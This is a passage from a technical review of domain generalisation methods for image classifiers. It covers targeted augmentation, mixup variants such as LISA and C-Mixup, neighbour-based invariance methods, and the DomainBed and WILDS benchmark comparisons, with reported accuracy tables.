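Generic augmentations such as mirroring randomise the direction the animal faces. Augmentations designed for domain invariance randomise both habitat and trees. A *targeted* augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat.

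Gao and colleagues analyse the difference in a linear model. Each domain has its own average for every domain-dependent feature, and the label depends on the averages of a few of these features, the useful ones. If there are fewer training domains than domain-dependent features, the useless features can help a model identify a training domain and so predict its typical label. More examples from the same domains don't fix this. The table applies their formulas to 250 training domains with 5 useful and 500 useless domain-dependent features. Domains differ from one another much more than examples within a domain do (a variance ratio of 10). C is the extra error in new domains, relative to the best linear model, from ignoring all 505 features.

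| Training | Extra error in new domains |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | At least 0.50 C |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | Exactly C |
| Targeted augmentation | At most 0.03 C |

The first row gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that domain-invariant augmentation is worse than none. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, domain-invariant augmentation was better when there were few domains and worse when there were many.

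They then designed targeted augmentations for three real datasets. For camera traps, they cut out each animal and paste it onto a background from a training camera that has also photographed the species. For tumour detection on Camelyon17, they randomly vary the colours of the two tissue stains. For bird calls, they paste each call into a recording from the same region and vary the sound levels. All tests use cameras, hospitals or microphones absent from training. The scores for animals and birds are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each species and weights rare and common species equally.

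| Dataset | No augmentation | Best competing method | Pasting onto any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (243 training cameras) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird calls (9 training microphones) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Tumours (accuracy) | – | 75.3% | – | 90.5% |

The competing methods include RandAugment, DANN, CORAL and IRM. Pasting onto any background (fourth column) tests the central idea, because it destroys the information about habitat. It still gives 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on camera traps and 5.9 of the 10 points gained on bird calls. Keeping the habitat information therefore helps, but most of the gain comes from breaking the link between a species and particular backgrounds.

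Targeted augmentation also helped when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, on the same data. It raised CLIP's score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5, and its accuracy on the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. On both datasets, CLIP without targeted augmentation did better than the smaller networks with it. At least for tumours, augmentation helps less when the starting model is better.

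Whether habitat is a useful feature depends on where the model will be used. Pasting cows only onto backgrounds where cameras have recorded cows would keep the association with pasture, which failed on the beach. Gao and colleagues assume that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, and they aim for low average error. Wang and colleagues aim for the lowest worst-case error over every domain that shares the causal mechanism, including domains where elephants appear in Guatemala. These two goals can require opposite decisions about the same feature.

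### When the invariance is wrong

The range of a rotation matters for handwritten digits, because a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether any features are truly invariant to rotation and still identify the digit. Wang and colleagues treat rotation as harmless for digits, and Ilse and colleagues train on rotations through the full circle. The domains in Ilse and colleagues' test are rotated by at most 90 degrees, so the full circle covers far more than the shift requires.

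Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. If all ten digits are equally common, a model that classifies every 9 as a 6 but makes no other mistakes is still 90% accurate, although its accuracy on 9s is zero. Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Kirichenko and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these losses reflect ambiguous labels. For example, given a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, a model trained on random crops may answer "monitor". If the photograph is labelled "desk", this reasonable answer is marked wrong. Better labels would remove that loss, but they wouldn't stop a model from confusing 9s with 6s.

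The right invariance can also differ between tasks that look similar. Singhal, Esteves and colleagues mention in *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023) that rotation invariance can help to tell kinds of flowers apart but hurt animal recognition.

A model shows *excessive invariance* when a change to the input alters the input's meaning but not the model's output. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied this fault. Researchers usually look for the opposite one, in which a tiny change to the input alters the output but not the meaning. As with conflicting training labels, an invariant model can't be right about both versions of an input whose correct label has changed. If the change alters the correct label for a share q of inputs, the model's error rates on the original and altered inputs sum to at least q.

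Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves something like a 3. A model that ignores the erasure could score 100% on an ordinary test set, which may contain only unaltered images, and still be wrong about every altered 8. A test of consistency would make things worse, since the model would score well for giving the same answer to the original and the altered image. Training a model to keep its output constant within a fixed distance of every example carries the same risk if that distance is large enough to reach another class.

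### When nobody knows the shift

A learned transformation can capture only differences that appear among the training domains. With a single domain, another option is to let the labels limit the transformations. Singhal and colleagues train a second network that looks at each picture x and predicts a distribution over transformations for it. The classifier then averages its predictions over samples from this distribution. Both networks minimise the classification loss, and the second also gets a reward, with weight α, for spreading its probability widely. Without the reward, the distribution shrinks to a single transformation as the model overfits. For a picture with label y, the ideal distribution is

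p(T | x) ∝ (probability of y given T(x))^(1/α).

For example, suppose the classifier gives "6" a probability of 0.9 for an upright 6, 0.9 after a quarter turn and 0.1 after a half turn. With α = 0.5, the three rotations get probabilities of 49.7%, 49.7% and 0.6%. The model learns to ignore quarter turns of a 6 but not half turns, while for a 0 it could ignore both. An earlier method, Augerino, learns one range of transformations for the whole dataset, so a few sensitive pictures can narrow the range for all of them.

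Singhal and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness on several datasets of small photographs. Their experiments use only geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and shear, so they don't address backgrounds or hospital stains. The approach also depends on conflicts within the training data. It rejects the half turn because the data contain 9s. Without them, the classifier could label upside-down 6s as "6", and it would then label real 9s as "6" too.

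The model can also adapt to an unfamiliar pose at test time, by searching for a transformation that brings the object closer to a familiar pose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz see promise in such adaptation. They argue that nobody can test a method's assumed invariance in advance, and that "only time can tell" whether the choice was good. Montasser and colleagues propose doing well on as many candidate transformations as possible, which hedges against a bad choice, but somebody still has to supply the candidates. The targeted augmentations in the 2025 work mentioned earlier have the same limit, since someone usually has to analyse the shift before designing them.

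## Smoothness between neighbouring and interpolated examples

Augmentation changes one input at a time, whereas the last kind of invariance concerns pairs of examples. Papers often conflate two ideas about it. The first is that similar examples should get similar features, and the second is that a model's prediction should change at a constant rate on the way from one example to another. The paper that Lee and colleagues cite for invariance to local interpolations is about the first idea and doesn't interpolate between inputs.

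### Neighbours on a teacher graph

*Smooth Neighbors on Teacher Graphs for Semi-supervised Learning* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduces SNTG, a method for learning with few labels that links examples to one another. Earlier methods added noise to each unlabelled input and penalised the network if its prediction changed. Luo and colleagues link examples because a network's predictions can be smooth around every single example and still change erratically between them.

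It uses two versions of the network. The *student* is the network in training. The *teacher* supplies targets for the unlabelled examples, and is usually an average of the student's past predictions or past weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. The teacher predicts a class for every example in a random batch.
2. Two examples count as neighbours if the teacher puts them in the same class. The result is a graph with Wᵢⱼ = 1 for neighbours and Wᵢⱼ = 0 for all other pairs.
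3. The student computes features h(x), and each sampled pair adds a loss of ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖² if Wᵢⱼ = 1, or max(0, m − ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖)² if Wᵢⱼ = 0.
4. The student's weights change so as to reduce this loss, the ordinary loss on the labelled examples and the older penalty for sensitivity to noise.

The loss pulls neighbours together and pushes other pairs apart until they are a distance m from each other. With m = 1, two examples at a distance of 2 add a loss of 4 if they are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The graph-based loss starts with a low weight because the teacher makes many mistakes early on.

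Two images are neighbours here if the teacher gives them the same label, even if they differ in every pixel. Luo and colleagues found that linking images this way cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 16.55% to 13.62%, whereas linking each image to the ten with the most similar pixels cut it only to 16.13%. The method seems to work mainly by gathering each class into a tight cluster, so the invariance is not very local.

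The table shows what SNTG added to existing methods.

| Dataset and number of labels | Existing method | Error without SNTG | Error with SNTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Adversarial noise and entropy penalty | 10.55% | 9.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | Random noise | 31.65% | 21.23% |
| SVHN, 500 | Teacher with averaged weights | 4.18% | 3.99% |
| MNIST, 20 | Random noise | 6.32% | 1.36% |

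The gains are largest with very few labels, and the gain on SVHN is smaller than the variation between runs. All these errors were measured on standard test sets, so they reflect performance at semi-supervised learning, not accuracy under distribution shift. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced 90% of the SVHN training labels with random ones. Accuracy stayed above 93% with SNTG and fell to 73% without it, but the test images still came from the training distribution.

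Under a real distribution shift, the graph could do the same harm as wrongly guessed labels in class-conditional matching. If the teacher labels cows on beaches as camels, the loss pulls their features towards those of camels.

### Neighbours from a single domain

In *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023) tested a neighbour method on new domains. Their model compares a picture's features with those of a set of labelled pictures and averages the set's labels, with weights proportional to exp(−distance). If the set contains only a cow at distance 1 and a camel at distance 2, the model gives "cow" a probability of 73%.

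During training, the comparison set contains equal numbers of each class and comes from one domain at a time. Suppose one hospital's tissue stain is purple and another's is pink. If every comparison picture is purple, the colour of a new picture does not favour either label, "tumour" or "healthy". The next table includes a version without this restriction. ISIC contains pictures of skin lesions from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite pictures from several world regions.

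| Training | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | ISIC (F1 score) | FMoW (accuracy in worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 58.2% | 32.6% |
| Comparison with all domains | 72.0% | 61.9% | 31.6% |
| Comparison with one domain at a time | 80.0% | 69.6% | 35.0% |

Some of the figures for other methods come from earlier papers, but the last two rows are a direct comparison. Predicting from neighbours helped little by itself, and most of the gain came from choosing which neighbours to compare. But the restriction alone wouldn't solve the first cow example, because the ground predicts the animal within each domain. A variant that also penalises disagreement between the domains' predictions is better suited to that problem, but it performed about the same on these three datasets.

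### Training on mixtures

The second idea, a constant rate of change, is the basis of mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced in *mixup*. It draws two random training examples and trains on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ with the label ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

If λ is 0.7, blending a picture of a cow with one of a camel gives a faint camel overlapping a stronger cow, and the target is 70% "cow" and 30% "camel". The algorithm draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A small α gives values close to 0 or 1, so training is almost ordinary, and a large α gives values close to ½. AugMix also blends pictures, but only versions of the same one.

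Mixup lowered the error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.6% to 22.1% after long training. These results are again on the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues' closest test to a distribution shift used adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Against a simple one-step attack, mixup reduced the error from 90.7% to 75.2%. Against a stronger attack that repeats the step ten times, the networks trained with and without mixup were both wrong on more than 99% of pictures.

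*Interpolation consistency training* extends mixup to unlabelled inputs u and u′. Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, train a student f and a teacher f′ so that

f(λu + (1 − λ)u′) ≈ λf′(u) + (1 − λ)f′(u′).

The teacher's two predictions replace the missing labels, and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 7.29%, clearly better than SNTG's 9.89%. With 500 labels on SVHN, it was 4.23%, slightly worse than SNTG's 3.99%. Without an averaged teacher, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 11.19%, so the low error isn't due to interpolation alone. Like SNTG, the method was not tested under distribution shift.

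### Linear change is not invariance

If two examples have the same label, mixup's target is constant along the line between them, and a model that fits it is invariant to movement along that line. If their labels differ, the target changes at a steady rate. Between a cow and a camel, for example, the target probability of "cow" falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 at equal steps. A model with a constant output along this line would give the cow and the camel the same prediction.

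A theorem by Verma and colleagues makes the difference precise. Let g(a) be the model's output after moving a fraction a of the way from u to u′. If the teacher is the model itself, the loss compares g(a) with (1 − a)g(0) + a·g(1). Their Taylor expansions are

g(0) + a·g′(0) + ½a²·g″(0) + … and g(0) + a·g′(0) + ½a·g″(0) + …

The slope g′(0) appears in both and cancels, so the difference starts with the second derivative. The loss therefore penalises curvature but allows the output to change steeply if the change is linear. Verma and colleagues note that slopes can still shrink because confident predictions lie on the flat part of the sigmoid that produces the probability. They conclude that the method should work best when the model's predictions on the unlabelled data are confident, and a small simulation was consistent with this.

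Training a model to predict linearly between examples can also change its predictions on the original examples. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the label is positive in a quarter of cases at x = −1 and three quarters at x = 1. Ordinary logistic regression reproduces both frequencies exactly. Mixup also trains the model towards a straight line between them, which a logistic curve can't match, so the fitted curve is slightly flatter. The effect is tiny here (solving for the optimum gives about 74.8% instead of 75% at x = 1), but it occurs even with unlimited data.

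### When the midpoint belongs to another class

Mixup can do much worse when a mixture of two examples lands on a third. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of three points on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. The midpoint of the two A examples is the B example, but mixup labels it A.

If λ is always ½, three of the nine equally likely ordered pairs produce the point 1. The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) give it the label A, and the pair (1, 1) gives it the label B. The best prediction at 1 therefore assigns A a probability of ⅔, although the correct label is B. The probability of A from a small trained network approaches ⅔ as α grows and λ concentrates around ½.

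| α | At 0 (class A) | At 1 (class B) | At 2 (class A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

With α = 1, mixtures of 0 and 2 spread over the whole interval. Too few land near 1 to outweigh the B example, so the network classifies all three points correctly. Chidambaram and colleagues also construct datasets on which even α = 1 fails.

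They prove that the best mixup classifier gets every training example right if no example lies on a line between two others, at least one of which has a different label. Photographs have so many pixels that they almost never line up like this. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training accuracy with mixup stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training even at α = 1,024. Misclassifying training examples is therefore more of a risk for data with few dimensions.

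This reassurance applies only to the training examples. If the B example appeared only in a new domain, the network would learn from the mixtures of 0 and 2 to label it A, and there would be no training example to correct the error.

### Choosing pairs to cancel a spurious feature

Ordinary mixup does not weaken the correlation between a spurious feature and the label. Suppose that half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 80% of cows on grass and 80% of camels on sand. If the label is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the ground is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, their correlation is 0.6. Mixing random pairs with weights λ and 1 − λ multiplies the covariance of ground and label by λ² + (1 − λ)², but it multiplies both variances by the same factor, so the correlation is still 0.6.

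Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, choose the pairs instead. Their method, LISA, alternates at random between two rules. If we treat the type of ground as the domain, they work as follows:

- *Same label, different domain.* LISA mixes a cow on grass with a cow on sand. The ground in the mixture is equally likely to lean towards grass or sand, for cows and camels alike, so it no longer predicts the label.
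- *Same domain, different label.* LISA mixes a cow on grass with a camel on grass. The ground stays the same while the label varies with λ, so only the animals' shapes can explain the label.

The correlation between ground and label is exactly zero under either rule if λ is equally likely to be above or below ½.

The cancellation depends on the domain being the spurious feature itself. In the first cow example, the domains are two places where 80% and 90% of cows stand on grass. Mixing cows across them leaves the average ground for cows at 0.7, the same as in the pooled data, so nothing cancels. In Yao and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, the domain label is the digit's colour, so LISA is given the feature to remove, whereas IRM had to infer it in its original test.

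The first tests cover shifts in which every combination of class and domain occurs in training, but some are rare. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination. Upweighting is ordinary training with more weight on rare combinations.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | CelebA (faces) | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
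| Ordinary mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

As expected from the correlation argument, ordinary mixup barely helps on Colored MNIST and hurts performance on two other datasets. It also makes the domain easier to identify from the model's outputs on Colored MNIST, with 92% accuracy compared with 83% for ordinary training and 58% for LISA.

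The second set uses domains that are absent from training, which is the harder problem. RxRx1 contains microscope pictures of cells from different experimental batches, Amazon contains product reviews by different people, and MetaShift contains photographs with different backgrounds. Each column uses a different measure, so results should only be compared within a column.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon | MetaShift |
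|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 32.8% | 29.9% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary mixup | 71.2% | 34.2% | 26.5% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Mixing within one class and domain | 75.5% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| LISA | 77.1% | 35.5% | 31.9% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

LISA is best on all five, but most of the gains are around two points. The largest, on Camelyon17, is about the size of the standard deviation between runs (6.5 points), and Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentation was far more accurate there. When Yao and colleagues made the MetaShift backgrounds increasingly unlike those in training, LISA's lead over the best competitor grew from 1.2 to 3.3 points. But when the backgrounds differed most, its worst-group accuracy was only 37.5% on a two-class task, where random guessing would average 50%.

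### Mixing or rebalancing

Choosing pairs also changes how often each kind of example appears in training. In the last cow example, 40% of pictures show cows on grass, 10% cows on sand, 10% camels on grass and 40% camels on sand. The rule "same domain, different label" pairs each picture with one of the other animal on the same ground. The partners are therefore 10% cows on grass, 40% cows on sand, 40% camels on grass and 10% camels on sand. Together, the original pictures and their partners contain 25% of each combination, so the ground no longer predicts the animal, even before any pictures are mixed.

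Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, prove a general version of this. Pairing examples with different labels always makes the class frequencies at least as even as before, and exactly equal if there are two classes. To find out how much this matters, they trained models on the same selected pairs without mixing them, using five datasets on which selective mixing had previously worked. Earlier studies had left out this comparison.

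- On Waterbirds, the best selective mixing was no better than simply sampling every combination of class and background equally often.
- On CivilComments, the best rule for choosing pairs worked even better without mixing.
- On hospital readmissions and the subject categories of scientific papers, ordinary mixup and rebalancing each helped, and selective mixing roughly added up the two effects.
- On yearbook portraits from different decades, mixing pictures of the same class helped although it leaves the class frequencies unchanged. Combining it with balanced classes gave the best result.

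Rebalancing works on these datasets because the test data happen to be more balanced than the training data. In the hospital records, for example, the more common class makes up 78% of the training data but only 67% of the later test data. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, the methods that had helped became harmful. They call the benefit partly accidental, which seems right, since future shifts may not be towards balance.

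LISA's own results are more favourable to mixing, because LISA beat upweighting on all four datasets in the first table. The two papers' results conflict on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Teney and colleagues make the more direct comparison, because they use the same pairs with and without mixing and rerun every method in the same code. Their main results for these two datasets come from linear classifiers on fixed features, but they report similar results when they train the whole network.

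Rebalancing can't explain all of LISA's gains on new domains. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues ignored the domain labels and mixed any two examples of the same class, because this worked best. This leaves the class frequencies unchanged, as in the yearbook experiment. Mixing within a class therefore seems to have a modest benefit of its own under distribution shift.

On the training distribution, the pattern is the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing only within classes gave an error of 5.23% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training (5.18%), while mixing across classes gave 4.24%. On the five datasets with new domains, ordinary mixup helped on two and hurt on three. The evidence under shift is therefore better for mixing within classes, which encourages invariance. Mixing across classes, the form that made mixup popular, mostly improves accuracy on new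 data from the training distribution.

### Continuous labels

When the label is a number, two examples rarely have exactly the same label, and averaging labels can produce nonsense. Suppose the task is to predict the direction a car is facing. Cars at 10° and 350° face almost the same way, but the average of their labels is 180°, the opposite direction.

*C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore mixes mainly examples with similar labels. Given example i, it chooses example j with a probability proportional to

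exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / (2σ²)).

With σ = 10°, a car whose label differs by 10° has a relative weight of 0.61, and one whose label differs by 30° has 0.01. The cars at 10° and 350° almost never form a pair, because their labels are 340° apart. A very large σ gives ordinary mixup.

The argument that C-Mixup improves OOD accuracy resembles the one for LISA's "same label, different domain" rule. Examples with similar labels often come from different domains, so mixing them should average out features that vary between domains, and the method needs no domain labels. Yao and colleagues prove that C-Mixup has a lower error than ordinary mixup under covariate shift in a linear model. But they assume that the training examples come in pairs with almost the same useful features and opposite irrelevant ones, which nearly guarantees that averaging a pair removes the irrelevant features.

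Across eleven datasets, C-Mixup's reported average improvement over the best earlier method is 5.82% in tests of OOD robustness and 6.56% in tests on the training distribution. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests use different datasets, but they are no evidence that C-Mixup helps more when the distribution shifts.

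## What controlled comparisons of the methods found

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced the method they tested. Each paper used its own network, data and settings, so a reported gain may come from a larger network or more careful tuning rather than from invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a shared test program, and used it to compare the best-known methods under identical conditions.

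### Nine algorithms, one set of rules

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, have artificial domains. The other five are PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photos) and DomainNet (six styles). The first version, from 2020, compares ordinary training (ERM) with eight alternatives. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN match features across domains, and IRM is designed to find an invariant predictor. The other three are mixup between pairs of domains, a form of worst-case training called Group DRO, and MLDG, which is designed to learn how to generalise from one training domain to another.

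The experiment works as follows:

1. Hide one domain for testing and train on the others.
2. For each algorithm, draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule, and record its accuracy in the hidden domain.
4. Do this for every domain of every dataset, then repeat the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

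This required training 45,900 networks. The version published at ICLR in 2021 added five algorithms, including risk extrapolation and SagNet (style-agnostic networks), and trained 58,000 networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. The first two columns use the same selection rule, which picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains.

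| Method | First version, training domains | Published version, training domains | Published version, held-out domain | Published version, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 67.0% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| SagNet | – | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
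| DANN | 66.4% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | – | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |

These results do not clearly support the idea that invariance across domains improves generalisation. In the first version, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever selection rule was used. The best method under training-domain selection, CORAL, was 0.2 points ahead of ordinary training, and IRM was one point behind.

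The published version repeats the claim that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point, but in its own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when the settings are chosen using a held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement was statistically significant. Under training-domain selection, CORAL and ordinary training have identical scores on the two MNIST datasets, which reduces CORAL's lead in the overall average. On the other five datasets, CORAL averages 64.6% and ordinary training 63.3%. On Office-Home alone, the gap is 2.2 points, about five times its standard error. With 13 rivals and seven datasets, a few large gaps would appear by chance, but a small real benefit from CORAL seems possible. The paper recommends either ordinary training or CORAL.

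Differences of this size are hard to measure. MMD's average fell by 3.5 points between the two versions of the study, mostly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The results are also close partly because of the study's design. Many of the methods behave like ordinary training when their penalty is close to zero, so a search over settings can usually find a network that does about as well as one trained the ordinary way.

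Earlier papers had reported much clearer gains over ordinary training, but their baselines were weaker. In the first version of the DomainBed paper, ordinary training beat the best published result on all four datasets compared, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. By the time the final version was published, a newer method, RSC, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, above the 85.5% of ordinary training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it reached 85.2%.

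### The network and the augmentation

On the five natural datasets, every method used the same augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey), so comparing the methods does not show what augmentation adds. The published version tests this separately for ordinary training. The averages below cover only the five natural datasets, since the MNIST networks used no augmentation.

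| Network | No augmentation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 62.5% | 63.3% |

The larger network adds about five points, far more than any invariance method. Augmentation adds less than one on average. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on TerraIncognita and 2.3 on PACS, but slightly lowered it on the other three datasets. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, these networks had already trained on augmented ImageNet pictures, so the test probably underestimates the benefit of augmentation. They suspect that the accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained networks in new domains depends mainly on their accuracy on ImageNet.

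### Choosing settings without the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose a penalty weight by checking accuracy on held-out data from the distribution they care about. In domain generalisation, no such data exist. DomainBed compares three substitutes:

- *Training-domain validation* uses held-out pictures from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain will resemble them.
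- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training domains and checks accuracy on the one left out, for each in turn. It assumes that all domains, including the new one, come from a common source.
- *Test-domain validation* uses pictures from the hidden domain, which makes it a form of cheating. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it to see what better selection could achieve. They limit it to one check per combination of settings and don't let it decide when training stops.

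The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of method. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST in the first version.

| Method | Training domains | Held-out domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

IRM appears useless if we look only at the first column, and effective if we look only at the last. DomainBed holds out each of the three Colored MNIST domains in turn. As in the original experiment, colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in these domains, and the digit does so 75% of the time in all three. When the 10% domain is held out, the validation pictures come from the other two, so a network that follows colour is right on about 85% of them and one that follows the digit on only 75%. Training-domain validation therefore rejects exactly those IRM settings that have worked.

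When one of the other two domains is hidden, the training data includes the reversed domain. Colour then predicts the label correctly only 45% or 50% of the time across the pooled data, so even ordinary training relies on the digit and can reach 75%. The average should therefore be (75 + 75 + 10) / 3, or about 53%, which is close to what both methods scored. With test-domain validation, IRM's average of 70.2% implies an accuracy of at least about 60% on the reversed colours.

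An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* fits this explanation. Adding a domain in which colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time left a wide gap between typical and worst-case accuracy. The gap nearly closed for all the methods tested when colour was right only 20% of the time in the added domain, presumably because the training data then always included a domain where the link between colour and label was reversed.

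Leave-one-domain-out validation fails badly here, though it seems more sensible. With three domains, hiding one for testing and another for validation leaves a single training domain, so IRM has no second domain to compare it with. If the reversed domain is one of the two available, a network trained on either will follow colour and be wrong on most pictures in the other. A network that has learned nothing is right half the time, so it scores better in validation. The rule may therefore select settings under which the network doesn't learn. That would give accuracies of 50%, 50% and 10%, an average of 36.7%, which is what ordinary training scored in the published version.

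In DomainBed's first version, ordinary training lost average accuracy when model selection switched from the training domains to a held-out domain. Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of that loss, so the result doesn't show that leaving out a domain is generally the worse rule. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) tried both rules with linear models on DomainBed's datasets. Leaving out whole domains gave similar or better accuracy and tended to select stronger regularisation, meaning simpler models.

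Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This is fair, particularly for IRM, whose penalty weight can't be too small or too large. But poorly chosen settings don't explain IRM's results on natural images. Even with test-domain validation, IRM scored below ordinary training on all five natural datasets in the published version, by between 0.7 points (VLCS) and 13.3 points (DomainNet).

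### Testing each kind of shift separately

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted their own datasets. They asked why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and noted that anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled a benchmark from shifts that occur in practice, including the tumour images of Camelyon17 and the camera-trap images of iWildCam.

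Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, note that the largest improvements on WILDS had come from larger models and better augmentation. Their own study used these two datasets and four artificial ones, and compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. Instead of accepting whatever shift a dataset happened to contain, they constructed three kinds. If the task is to recognise a shape and colour is irrelevant, they are:

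- *Spurious correlation:* in training, most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red.
- *Low-data drift:* only a handful of training pictures contain red shapes.
- *Unseen data shift:* no training picture contains a red shape.

In the test data, every combination of shape and colour is equally common. Wiles and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the training distribution, except for unseen shifts on the two natural datasets, where they used the separate validation domains that come with WILDS.

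The best approach depended on the shift:

| Shift | Most consistent methods |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation with CycleGAN, then standard augmentation and pretraining |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining on ImageNet and standard augmentation |

The domain generalisation methods (IRM, CORAL, DANN, SagNet and mixup between domains) gave limited improvements, mostly under low-data drift and unseen shifts. DANN was generally the best, but rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. CycleGAN's success under spurious correlation supports the earlier argument for learned transformations. But CycleGAN had a considerable advantage, because it learned to change the irrelevant attribute, such as colour, from training pictures labelled with that attribute.

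The two natural datasets did not follow the overall pattern. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN worked best for unseen hospitals, and pretraining did not always help. On iWildCam, changing the architecture worked best. Random colour changes were essential on two artificial datasets but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, where Gao and colleagues' more specific stain changes later helped. Details of the task mattered too. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label instead of shape in one artificial dataset, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes.

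The findings of DomainBed and of Wiles and colleagues agree fairly well, although Wiles and colleagues present theirs as a correction because they found progress over ordinary training. They credit most of that progress to pretraining and augmentation, which they count as methods. DomainBed already included both in ordinary training on natural images, and the remaining methods added little in either study.

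### Test domains in the pretraining data

Pretraining may help partly because the pretraining data already contain pictures like those in the test, as with the Instagram pictures mentioned earlier. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that even ImageNet's pictures and category labels may resemble those of the test domain. In many common settings, relying more on the pretrained weights and less on the training domains could raise test accuracy. The paper recommends comparing methods on networks that start from random weights or from pretraining without labels.

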